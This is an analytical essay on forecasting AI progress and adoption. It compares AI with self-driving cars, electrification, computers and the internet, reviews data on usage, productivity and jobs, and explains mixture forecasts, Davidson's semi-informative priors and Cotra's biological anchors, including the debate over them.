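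One of the undecided predictions may depend on the fact that better AI can help with AI research, whereas a better self-driving car doesn't help design its successor. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, unless there is a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably become good enough in 2027 for a company to prefer it to its entire human research staff. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

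If they are right, the history of self-driving cars will be a poor guide to the next few years. But outsiders can't check the estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Research also depends on choosing good questions, and AI did badly at that kind of judgement in METR's tests.

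### What the analogy predicts now that robotaxis have spread

In 2023 self-driving cars seemed to have stalled, and people who used them as an analogy for AI expected it to stall too. By October 2026, anyone could hail a driverless taxi in ten large American cities. The same analogy now suggests that AI will go through a long period of trials followed by rapid expansion.

It is much less clear how long the trials should last. Waymo's tenth city came twelve years after Karpathy's ride in 2014. Adding twelve years to the release of ChatGPT in 2022 gives 2034, which is also Alexander's median for AGI. But the tenth city came forty years after the 1986 truck, and adding forty years gives 2062. Nobody has a good reason to match ChatGPT with one of these demonstrations and not the other. Karpathy would also say the wait isn't over, because he counts self-driving as finished only when people no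 longer need driving licences.

The person who went from 50% to 44% because robotaxis were rare in 2023 should, on the same assumptions, have gone up to 75% if they had been common. Robotaxis arrived three years later, in a limited number of cities and with remote help, which is evidence somewhere between the two. Anyone who expected AGI later because robotaxis were missing should now partly reverse that change and expect it at least a little sooner.

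## Electricity, computers and the internet as guides to AI adoption

Electric motors were already driving machines in a few factories in the 1880s, but American manufacturers as a whole gained little from them until the 1920s. People who expect AI to change the economy slowly often cite this delay because it came after the technology worked, whereas self-driving cars took decades to become good enough to sell. People who expect faster change reply that AI has gained users more quickly than the personal computer or the internet did.

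### Why the first electric factories gained so little

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known account of the delay in a 1990 paper. Economists were then puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and equipment. David replied that electricity had once been just as disappointing. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, writes, following David, that the light bulb dates from 1879 and Edison's power stations in New York and London from 1881. By the turn of the century, electric light had reached only 3% of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both figures reached 50% only in about 1920.

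In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from it to each machine. The first factories to electrify mostly kept this system and replaced the engine with electric motors, each driving a group of machines through the old shafts. Engineers called this group drive, and it changed little about how people worked. The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings. Managers could arrange machines in the order the work required and repair one section without stopping the rest.

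Owners had good reasons to wait. A steam-powered factory that still worked was not worth scrapping, so new designs appeared first in growing industries that needed new buildings anyway. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's paper, lists tobacco, fabricated metals and transport equipment among them. Factories that added motors to old shafts often kept the old engines, which raised their costs and held down measured productivity. Architects and engineers also had to work out the new designs one site at a time, and power from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914.

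The horsepower figures collected by Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, show how far the motors had spread before the gains arrived. Dividing the capacity of electric motors by total factory power gives these shares:

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power |
|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% |
| 1904 | 12% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1914 | 39% |

The share roughly doubled between 1909 and 1919, but productivity still grew slowly. By 1929 the share was about 78%. Annual productivity growth in manufacturing was about five percentage points higher in the 1919–1929 decade than in the previous one, and it sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the surge to a new kind of factory built around electric power, which needed less fixed capital and made workers more productive.

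In David's comparison across industries, growth in electric motor capacity accounted for about half of the acceleration. Other changes, such as continuous production and shift work, may account for much of the rest. A forecaster who expects an equally large surge from AI would therefore probably be counting some gains that electric motors didn't cause.

### How the analogy did with computers

David compared computers with electricity before anyone knew what gains computers would bring, so his analogy is a fairer test than most. He noted that about as much time had passed between Intel's first memory chips and microprocessors and 1990 as between the introduction of the light bulb and the power station and 1900. If computers followed the same course as electricity, the gains were still to come.

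The productivity gains from computers came within a few years. American productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s and stayed high for about a decade. David was right about the order of events, and Pethokoukis writes that he "looked prescient". The timing matched less closely, since the gains from electricity took about 40 years from the first power stations and those from computers took about 25 from the first microprocessors. David had warned against taking the parallel too literally, and he gave no date against which to score his forecast.

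The starting date matters even more when people apply the analogy to AI. The current wave of AI arguably began in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, or in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Delay taken from | Length | Gains if AI's clock starts in 2012 | Gains if it starts in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power stations, 1881 | 40 years | 2052 | 2062 |
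| Microprocessors, about 1970 | 25 years | 2037 | 2047 |
| IBM's personal computer, 1981 | 14 years | 2026 | 2036 |

ChatGPT was a product that anyone could use, so it seems closer to the IBM machine or the power station than to a microprocessor. But those two comparisons give 2036 and 2062, and the history of electricity offers no reason to prefer one over the other.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor predicted

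Narayanan and Kapoor, who objected to estimating the probability of extinction from AI, based a general forecast on the analogies that suggest slow adoption. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also calls electricity and the internet "normal". They mean that people and institutions shape how such technologies spread and can keep control of them, not that AI is unimportant.

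*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in the methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy. The paper uses electrification as evidence for the limit on adoption, since factories took 40 years to show gains from electricity and had to change physically first.

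Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's transformative effects on the economy and society will be slow, "on the timescale of decades". They call this their median outcome and say that they haven't tried to quantify probabilities. They also expect people to remain in control of AI much more advanced than today's, and a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling it. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan forecasts that for labour, "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same."

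Narayanan and Kapoor's "decades" must mean at least two, which puts the transformation no earlier than about 2045 in their median case. It could also mean five, so the prediction is hard to score. It is closer to Alexander's forecast than it sounds, because his dates for AGI and for the diffusion gap imply that AI probably won't do half of knowledge work before 2040. The sharper disagreement is about the chance of a much earlier date, for which Narayanan and Kapoor give no probability.

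They do not forecast what happens after the world they describe. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial economy without being able to predict electricity or computers.

### How many people use AI

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have run the best-known comparison of generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code) with earlier technologies. They survey about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 online and weight the answers to match the population. Their questions follow the Current Population Survey, the government's main employment survey, which asked people about computers from 1984 and later about the internet. This lets them compare the three technologies a similar number of years after each was introduced.

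| Technology | Start of mass use | Share of adults using it about three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM's PC, 1981 | 20% |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | 30% |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 55% (August 2025) |

An online survey may miss people who avoid computers, and weighting by age or education doesn't fully correct for this gap. But the error would have to be very large to reverse the order.

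Cost explains much of the difference in how quickly these technologies spread. A personal computer cost thousands of dollars in 1984. Most early internet users already had a computer and a telephone line, and people who tried ChatGPT already had internet access and could use the chatbot for free. Each technology spread faster partly because the previous one had already reached people's homes. The internet was therefore the best guide to how many people would try AI, although it spread more slowly than AI did, and electricity was the worst, because houses had to be wired before anyone could use it.

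Generative AI use at work has grown less dramatically. About 37% of workers used it for their jobs in August 2025. About 25% used a computer at work in 1984, and the share reached 37% in 1989. The 1984 figure includes terminals connected to large central computers, which offices had before the PC, so the share using a PC was probably lower.

Counting firms instead of workers gives lower figures. In the Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, 3.7% used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% did two years later. The bureau then changed the question to cover any business function, and the share was about 18% around the start of 2026. Much of that increase came from the new wording. The figures for workers are higher partly because large firms employ many people but count only once, and partly because an employee can use a chatbot without the firm deciding to adopt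 AI.

### How much they use it

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to the comparison with the PC, arguing that generative AI might have spread much more slowly than the PC did after accounting for hours of use and the price of a PC. The users in adoption figures include both someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month and an accountant who works at a computer all day.

Data on working hours support the first part of this objection. In August 2025, 37% of workers used generative AI, but they used it during only about 5.7% of all working hours. That averages about 15% of a user's working week, or six hours out of forty.

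The share of working hours is also a closer match for David's figures, which measured the share of factory power that came from electric motors rather than the number of factories that had them. Motors supplied 5% of that power in 1899, about fifteen years after a factory first used them. Generative AI took less than three years to reach a similar share of working hours. If its share then grew at the same pace as that of motors, it would reach 25% around 2035 and 50% around 2045.

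The share of working hours in which people use AI has so far grown faster than electric motors' share did. It rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% nine months later, or about 55% a year, while the motors' share grew by about 19% a year from 1899 to 1904. At 55% a year, AI use would reach a quarter of working hours in early 2029. Nine months of survey data are a weak basis for such a projection, and an hour in which someone uses AI is not an hour of work done by AI. Still, a forecast based on electricity would have greatly underestimated how fast AI use grew, and one based on the number of users would have greatly overestimated how much people relied on AI.

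The computer may be a better guide to hours of AI use than electricity or the internet, but the usual figures from the 1980s count how many people used a computer at work, not how long they used it. For the same reason, these figures don't allow a proper test of the second part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, that AI may be spreading more slowly than the PC.

### Productivity

Bick, Blandin and Deming also asked how much time AI saved. The answers in August 2025 implied savings of about 1.6% of all working hours, and they calculated that AI could have raised American productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release. Spread over almost three years, this is less than half a percentage point a year. The surge in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s was about ten times as large, though it covered only one part of the economy.

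Even the 1.3% may be too high. Workers who finish early don't always produce more, and people can be badly wrong about how much time they have saved. In a trial by METR in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. AI has improved a great deal since then, so current systems may not slow programmers down, but the trial is still a good reason not to rely on workers' own estimates.

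AI's slow start was predictable from the history of both electricity and the computer. Pethokoukis explains that a new technology can even seem to reduce productivity at first, because firms pay for equipment and training before they get any extra output. This happened to factories that kept their steam engines while installing electric motors, and it happens to companies that pay for AI and also for employees to check all of the AI's work.

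American productivity began to accelerate at almost the same time as the internet opened to commerce, but this was partly a delayed effect of the computers that firms had already spent years buying and learning to use. The internet would therefore have misled a forecaster who took it as a sign that AI should raise productivity at once. AI could also benefit from earlier investment, because firms already keep most of their records in digital form. If so, the right delay might be closer to the PC's 14 years than to electricity's 40.

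### Jobs

In November 2026, RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, published a report on missing white-collar jobs. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) describes RAISE US as a nonprofit that helps workers retrain for an economy with AI and is funded by about two dozen companies and philanthropies.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, by the paper's definition. If employment had continued along its path from 2005 to 2019, there would be about 33.4 million, so the shortfall is 1.5 million jobs, or 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The paper finds that most of the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off.

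They also caution that AI may not fully explain the gap, because interest rates rose and companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic stopped doing so. The timing supports this caution. White-collar employment began to fall five months after ChatGPT's release, when hardly any firms had reorganised their work around AI, so something else must have caused at least the first part of the decline. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumption that the pre-pandemic trend would have continued.

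Figures for new workers are more direct evidence of an effect from AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, estimates that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI. Their initial earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. These comparisons remove some but not all of the effect of a weak economy. Technology companies, which employ many graduates in the exposed subjects, hired especially heavily during the pandemic and cut back especially hard afterwards.

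Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people asked Anthropic's Claude to do. They found no effect on employment, but real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in the occupations that used AI most. They suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. However, the estimated effect was largest among service workers and the lowest earners, and close to zero among the highest earners. Pay for the lowest earners had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, and the end of that rise may explain some of the apparent effect of AI.

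The findings about graduates are consistent with the lack of an effect on total employment. If new entrants make up 3% of an occupation each year and employers hire 10% fewer of them, the occupation's total employment falls by only 0.3% a year, which a comparison of whole occupations could easily miss.

None of the earlier technologies would have led a forecaster to expect fewer white-collar jobs within four years. White-collar employment grew as computers spread through offices in the 1980s and 1990s. The internet mainly hurt particular occupations, such as travel agents. Electricity eventually let American factories raise output without adding workers, but only after the factories had changed. They employed about as many people in 1929 as in 1919 while producing far more. If AI has caused much of the shortfall, the computer analogy has been the most misleading of the three, and the electricity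 analogy fits the kind of effect but not its timing. If interest rates and the end of the hiring boom explain nearly all of it, the computer analogy has been accurate so far.

### Wide use and reorganised work

People who favour slow analogies can accept all the figures for users and reply that the electricity comparison was always about reorganising work. An office that gives every employee a chatbot but keeps the same forms, meetings and approvals resembles a factory that attached an electric motor to its old shafts. Narayanan and Kapoor make this reply in a later guide to their position. daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* summarises the reply as the view that meaningful integration takes time even when people have instant access to the tools.

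Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein found that at the end of 2000, about 89% of American workplaces with at least 100 employees used the internet for basic purposes such as email and browsing, but only about 13% used it to change how they did business. Epoch AI's survey of workers found a similar gap in 2026 between using AI for a task and handing the task over to it.

One of David's own doubts about his analogy strengthens the case for delay. Factory buildings wear out, so owners eventually had to replace them and could then choose a better design, but a company's records, rules and habits don't wear out in the same way. An insurer could keep handling claims through the same steps for fifty years unless a competitor forced it to change. By this reasoning, offices might take longer to reorganise around AI than factories did around electric motors.

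The first part of the counter-reply is that switching to AI costs a business less than switching to unit drive did. Unit drive required a new building, whereas an office can use AI through the computers it already owns. Data centres are extremely expensive, but AI companies and their investors pay for them in advance, and one data centre can serve thousands of offices. A business can also try out a change before committing to it, which a factory owner could not do with a new building. For example, an insurer can run a new way of handling claims beside the old one for a month and drop it if it fails.

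AI might also do much of its own installation. Electrification had to wait for a generation of architects and engineers to learn the new designs, and each of them could work on only a few factories at a time. If an AI system learned to reorganise a claims department, the company that made it could run thousands of copies. Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, imagines a firm signing a contract with an AI company one day and the AI starting to integrate itself with the firm's systems the next. He says it could also plan the training of the firm's human employees.

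He also expects AI to improve while it spreads. At the median, he expects the step from AI that can do most knowledge work to AI that is clearly smarter than the best human experts to take less time than the diffusion gap. So in most of his futures, offices would still be adopting the first kind of AI when the second appeared. Electric motors also improved between 1900 and 1920, but they couldn't redesign the factory. Rapid improvement could also slow AI adoption for a while, because firms that expect a much better system next year have a reason to delay an expensive reorganisation.

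The argument about self-installation is mostly about AI that doesn't exist yet, since even coding agents still need people to direct much of their work. Even a very capable AI couldn't decide on its own who is legally responsible for a rejected insurance claim or persuade a manager to close a department. Regulators and unions may also object. Alexander accepts that regulation could cause a long delay, but notes that it has held up Waymo by only about five years and that many kinds of office work need no government approval.

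New firms could avoid much of this trouble because they have no old procedures to replace. In David's account, the best electric factories appeared first in industries that were building new plants anyway. If the same happens with AI, the early gains should appear in young companies and growing industries before they are visible in the average for the whole economy. The speed of the change would then depend partly on how fast new firms can take customers from old ones. For example, an insurer with an inefficient claims department may survive for a long time because its customers seldom switch.

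### The 2026 restatement

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with Rishi Bommasani on 10 November 2026, when the three announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they describe advanced AI as a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress will.

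They place this view between two others. Technological determinists, in their account, think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle to its use. People at the opposite extreme treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster but clinical trials would still take years. A defender of existing institutions might accept that delay, whereas they want to ask whether drug testing could also become faster, for example by replacing some of it with computer simulation.

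The emphasis has changed since 2025. The first essay argued that keeping AI under control would not require drastic policies. The new one calls for "dramatic institutional change" so that society can adapt. These positions are compatible, because controlling AI is a different problem from adapting to it, but the new essay sounds more urgent. Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test it. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents.

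None of the four theses in the new statement contains a date or a number of years. The link to the 2025 essay suggests that its authors still stand by "decades", but a reader could accept all four theses and expect the transformation in 2035 or in 2070. To turn the theses into a forecast, someone would have to estimate how long particular organisations take to change and how much of that time AI could save. For drug testing, this would mean estimating how many years simulation could cut from trials and how soon regulators would accept its results.

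## Using several analogies in one weighted forecast

If we count from ChatGPT's release, the analogy with IBM's personal computer puts AI's productivity gains in 2036, and the analogy with the first power stations puts them in 2062. A forecaster who is unsure which analogy fits better can treat each as a hypothesis about how AI will spread, assign each a probability, and average their predictions, weighted by those probabilities.

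### Averaging the predictions

The result is called a mixture forecast:

P(E) = w₁P(E | H₁) + w₂P(E | H₂) + … + wₙP(E | Hₙ).

E is the event, each H is the hypothesis that AI will follow a particular earlier technology, and each w is the probability, or weight, of that hypothesis.

In an invented example, a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that AI will be in "wide use" within ten years, meaning that most office workers hand whole tasks to it every day.

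| AI spreads like | Weight | Chance of wide use within ten years | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Computers | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Smartphones | 20% | 95% | 19% |
| Total | 100% | | 37% |

More than half of the 37% comes from smartphones, the analogy with the lowest weight. If the forecaster had dropped smartphones as unlikely and split their 20% weight equally between the other two analogies, the forecast would have been 22.5%.

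Forecasters should average probabilities, not dates. The average of 2036 and 2062 is 2049, which neither analogy suggests, and a firm that planned for 2049 would be thirteen years early or late. Averaging makes sense for two thermometer readings of the same temperature, because the truth probably lies between them, but at most one of these analogies can be right.

### Updating the weights

Suppose that two years later a fifth of office workers already hand whole tasks to AI. The forecaster thinks this early adoption had a 5% chance of happening if AI spreads like electricity, 20% if it spreads like computers and 60% if it spreads like smartphones. Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

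new wᵢ = wᵢP(D | Hᵢ) / [w₁P(D | H₁) + … + wₙP(D | Hₙ)],

where D is the new evidence.

| AI spreads like | Old weight | Chance of the early adoption | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 40% | 5% | 2% | 9% |
| Computers | 40% | 20% | 8% | 36% |
| Smartphones | 20% | 60% | 12% | 55% |
| Total | 100% | | 22% | 100% |

With the new weights, the chance of wide use is

0.09 × 0.05 + 0.36 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.67.

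This assumes that early adoption matters only as evidence about which analogy is right. But if AI spreads like electricity and starts quickly, its chance of wide use within ten years is probably above 5%. The forecaster may therefore need to change the analogies' predictions as well as their weights.

The forecaster must also avoid using the same evidence twice. If they chose the weights of 40%, 40% and 20% after hearing about the early adoption, the weights may already reflect it. Updating on it again would raise the forecast from 67% to 84% without any new information.

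### A share for "none of these"

Suppose the forecaster reserves 20% for the possibility that AI won't spread like any of the three, and reduces the other weights in proportion. They then have to estimate what would happen in that case, which is awkward because nobody has described it. Suppose they estimate a 50% chance of wide use and a 30% chance of early adoption if AI spreads like none of the three.

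| AI spreads like | Weight before the evidence | Weight after it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 32% | 7% |
| Computers | 32% | 27% |
| Smartphones | 16% | 41% |
| None of these | 20% | 25% |
| **Forecast of wide use** | **40%** | **63%** |

The reserve moves both forecasts towards 50%, from 37% to 40% and from 67% to 63%. The 50% was a guess, and other guesses would put the second forecast anywhere from 50% to 75%.

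The reserve matters more when the evidence is surprising under every analogy. Suppose AI use instead rises quickly and then halves, and this had a 0.1% chance under electricity, 1% under computers and 2% under smartphones. A forecaster with no reserve would end up at 65%, nearly as high as after the early adoption, even though the collapse was unlikely under all three analogies. If the collapse had a 10% chance under "none of these", the weight on "none of these" would rise from 20% to 75%. The forecaster would then know to look for a better set of hypotheses.

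### How the weights go wrong

A common mistake is to count nearly the same analogy twice. With equal weights, the three technologies give a 47% chance of wide use. If the forecaster adds tablet computers as a fourth analogy, also with a 95% chance, the forecast rises to 59%. But tablets and smartphones use much of the same software and come from many of the same companies, so adding tablets provides little new evidence. It would be better to split one weight between them. The personal computer and the internet overlap too, because most early internet users already owned a computer.

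Forecasters can also choose weights to suit the answer they want. With these three analogies, they can get any forecast from 5% to 95%, and someone who wants 70% can use weights of 10%, 30% and 60%. To guard against this, forecasters can write down the weights before working out the total. They can also publish the separate predictions, so that people who disagree with the weights can substitute their own.

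### Davidson's yearly chance of AGI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied these ideas to AGI, which he defined as programs able to do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, and each year heard only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI. He asked what chance of AGI by the end of 2036 that person should have given in 2021.

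Davidson started with a rule from the mathematician Laplace. If something has failed n times and never succeeded, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. After 64 years without AGI, from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in 2021 and about a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. Davidson thought this was too high, because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten.

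He replaced it with a more general rule:

chance of AGI in the next year = 1/(N + n/v).

The chance in the very first year is 1/N, n is the number of failed years, and v controls how quickly failure lowers the chance. Davidson usually set v to 1. If the first-year chance was 1 in 300, the chance for 2021 is 1/(300 + 64), or 1 in 364. If 2021 passes without AGI, the chance for 2022 is 1 in 365, and so on. The probability that all sixteen years up to 2036 pass without AGI is

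363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 0.958,

because everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. That leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

Sixty-four years of failure only reduced the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, so the forecast depends mostly on the first-year chance. A first-year chance of 1 in 100 gives 8.9% by 2036, and 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5%.

Davidson chose this number by comparing AGI with four reference classes, which his report for Open Philanthropy sets out:

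| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | Davidson's view of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000, with estimates of 1 in 300 and 1 in 50 | Most informative |
| Possible high-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, or more strictly below 1 in 300 | Weakly informative |
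| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

The conjectures had the best data, but Davidson doubted that proving one is much like building AGI. For the class he found most relevant, he listed 11 achievements with a median completion time of 75 years, and tried to correct for having picked successes. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300, without using a formula to combine the classes. He called all the arguments fairly weak.

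Davidson did use explicit weights for a different choice, how to measure effort. Counting researchers' work instead of years raises the central estimate from 4% to 8%, and counting the computing power used to train AI raises it to 15%, because both were growing fast and the next sixteen years would add a large amount compared with the total so far. He gave each of the three measures a weight of 30% and the possibility that AGI is impossible 10%, then updated the weights to account for the failure to build AGI by 2020. If he had given the whole 90% to the rule based on years, for example, the update would have raised the weight on "impossible" from 10% to about 12%.

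Davidson's central estimate was 8% by 2036 and only 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036. He says he sometimes adjusted the inputs according to whether the resulting probability seemed reasonable. This can catch absurd inputs, such as the 50% that Laplace's rule gives for the first year, but it makes the 8% depend more on what he already believed.

The method ignores progress in AI, so its estimate has fallen since 2020 even as AI went from writing passable paragraphs to completing software tasks that take people a day or more. After six more years without AGI, the 1-in-300 rule gives a 2.6% chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036, down from 4.2% for the original period. Davidson excluded evidence from AI progress on purpose and intended his result as a starting point. In 2021 he thought such evidence would lower the forecast for the next few years, because the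 best AI was then so far from AGI, but it would now raise the forecast. To get from his 8% to 50%, a forecaster would need evidence about 11 or 12 times as likely to appear if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone would be able to afford the computation needed to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She released her work in September 2020 in *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that the estimates were "very much in flux".

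Nobody knew how much computation such AI would need, so Cotra used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One counts the computation done in one person growing up, and another counts the computation done in all of evolution. Three assume a neural network that does about as much computation as a human brain. They differ in the horizon, which is how much experience the network needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. The last also assumes a network that does about as much computation as a brain, but with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

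The amounts below come from Epoch AI, and the weights come from Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. *Biological Anchors* gives the short horizon 20% and the long horizon 15%, while Epoch AI gives them 15% and 20%.

| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon, up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
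| Medium horizon, up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon, up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| All the anchors are too low | | 10% |

The probability for a given year is roughly the sum of the weights of the anchors whose computation a company could afford by then. If a company could afford the equivalent of 10³⁴ operations, it would have enough for the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, whose weights sum to 35%. At 10³⁵, it would also have enough for the medium-horizon anchor, and the probability would be 65%. Cotra's actual calculation was smoother because she gave each anchor a wide range.

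She then estimated how fast the affordable amount of computation would grow. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to three years, and the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years. She also expected spending on the largest projects to double every two years from 2025 until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Combining her estimates, she gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

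In August 2022 Cotra revised her own forecast, moving the median from 2050 to about 2040 and the probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. By Bayes' rule, this implies evidence about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. But part of the change came from a lower standard for transformative AI. She now counted AI that could automate most AI research, because it could soon develop the rest. This made short horizons more plausible, and she added a separate anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. She also found that her estimate of the computation a dollar bought in 2020 had been nearly ten times too low.

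### The dispute over the anchors

Yudkowsky thought the whole method was wrong. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) opens with an imaginary conversation in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had predicted human-level AI by about 2010. Moravec based his prediction on when a computer would match the brain's processing power, but people could have such a computer without knowing how to program it. Yudkowsky expected Cotra's estimates to fail in a similar way, because the first AGI might use computation so differently from both brains and the networks of 2020 that her quantities wouldn't apply to it. He also suspected that a network like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, wouldn't get much better than GPT-3 even if it were scaled up to the size of a brain.

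Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the date. According to a half-joking rule called Platt's Law, forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away, and Cotra's 2020 report had a median of 2050. He implied that a model with so many adjustable inputs could easily produce a date people already found comfortable. Alexander had a similar worry in Astral Codex Ten, since four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050 even though the estimates of computation differed by a factor of up to 10¹⁷. When Alexander changed the weights and made several assumptions about spending, growth and prices less optimistic, the median moved only to about 2065.

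In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued that Cotra had estimated when one very expensive route to AGI would become affordable, and that by then somebody would have used either that route or a cheaper one. She had not assumed that AGI would come from the methods of 2020. He had made the same argument on his blog, Cold Takes, where he described the anchors as bounding the date rather than pinpointing it. Cotra accepted that the possibility of a cheaper route could make her dates too late, but thought that obstacles such as data shortages or regulation could make them too early. She therefore treated 2050 as a central estimate.

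Karnofsky also thought that Yudkowsky had exaggerated the fit with Platt's Law. His own median for transformative AI was forty years away, and he knew people who had read the same report and expected it within fifteen. He considered Moravec's prediction impressive for 1988, when most people would have dismissed the question.

The reply answers the charge that Cotra ignored new methods. But the expensive route sets a bound only if it would work, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. Karnofsky thought that something not too far from GPT-3, with decades of improvements, probably would work. They therefore disagreed mainly about how far existing methods could go, which can't be settled from biology.

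People also disagreed about whether to average Cotra's result with other forecasts. In another Cold Takes post, Karnofsky listed several methods side by side, including the anchors and Davidson's forecast, which was based only on how long and how hard people had tried. A reader who reviewed Cotra's draft thought it was a mistake to average her dates with those from other models and recommended adjusting her inputs to reflect whatever was missing. The reader has a point, at least about Davidson's forecast, because Davidson deliberately left out evidence that Cotra used. His 8% is a starting point for a forecast like hers, and averaging the two would discard part of that evidence.

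### What later evidence shows about the anchors

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Alexander reviewed the forecast again. The useful measure is effective computation, the number of operations multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Cotra had expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was nearly right about spending and chip prices. The error came mostly from algorithms, whose efficiency tripled each year instead of improving by about 30%. Cotra had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model, and she relied mainly on one paper about image recognition.

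A simple calculation shows why this mattered more than the weights. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020. If effective computation kept growing at a constant rate, the largest training runs would reach the anchors in these years:

| Anchor | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
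| Long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's own dates were later than the middle column because she expected growth to slow after 2025. At 3.6-fold growth a year, a tenfold error in an anchor moves the date by less than two years, while the error in the growth rate moves the medium-horizon date by ten. Alexander found that using only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days would have given almost the same result. He wasn't sure whether the weighting had worked as intended or the high and low anchors had cancelled out by luck.

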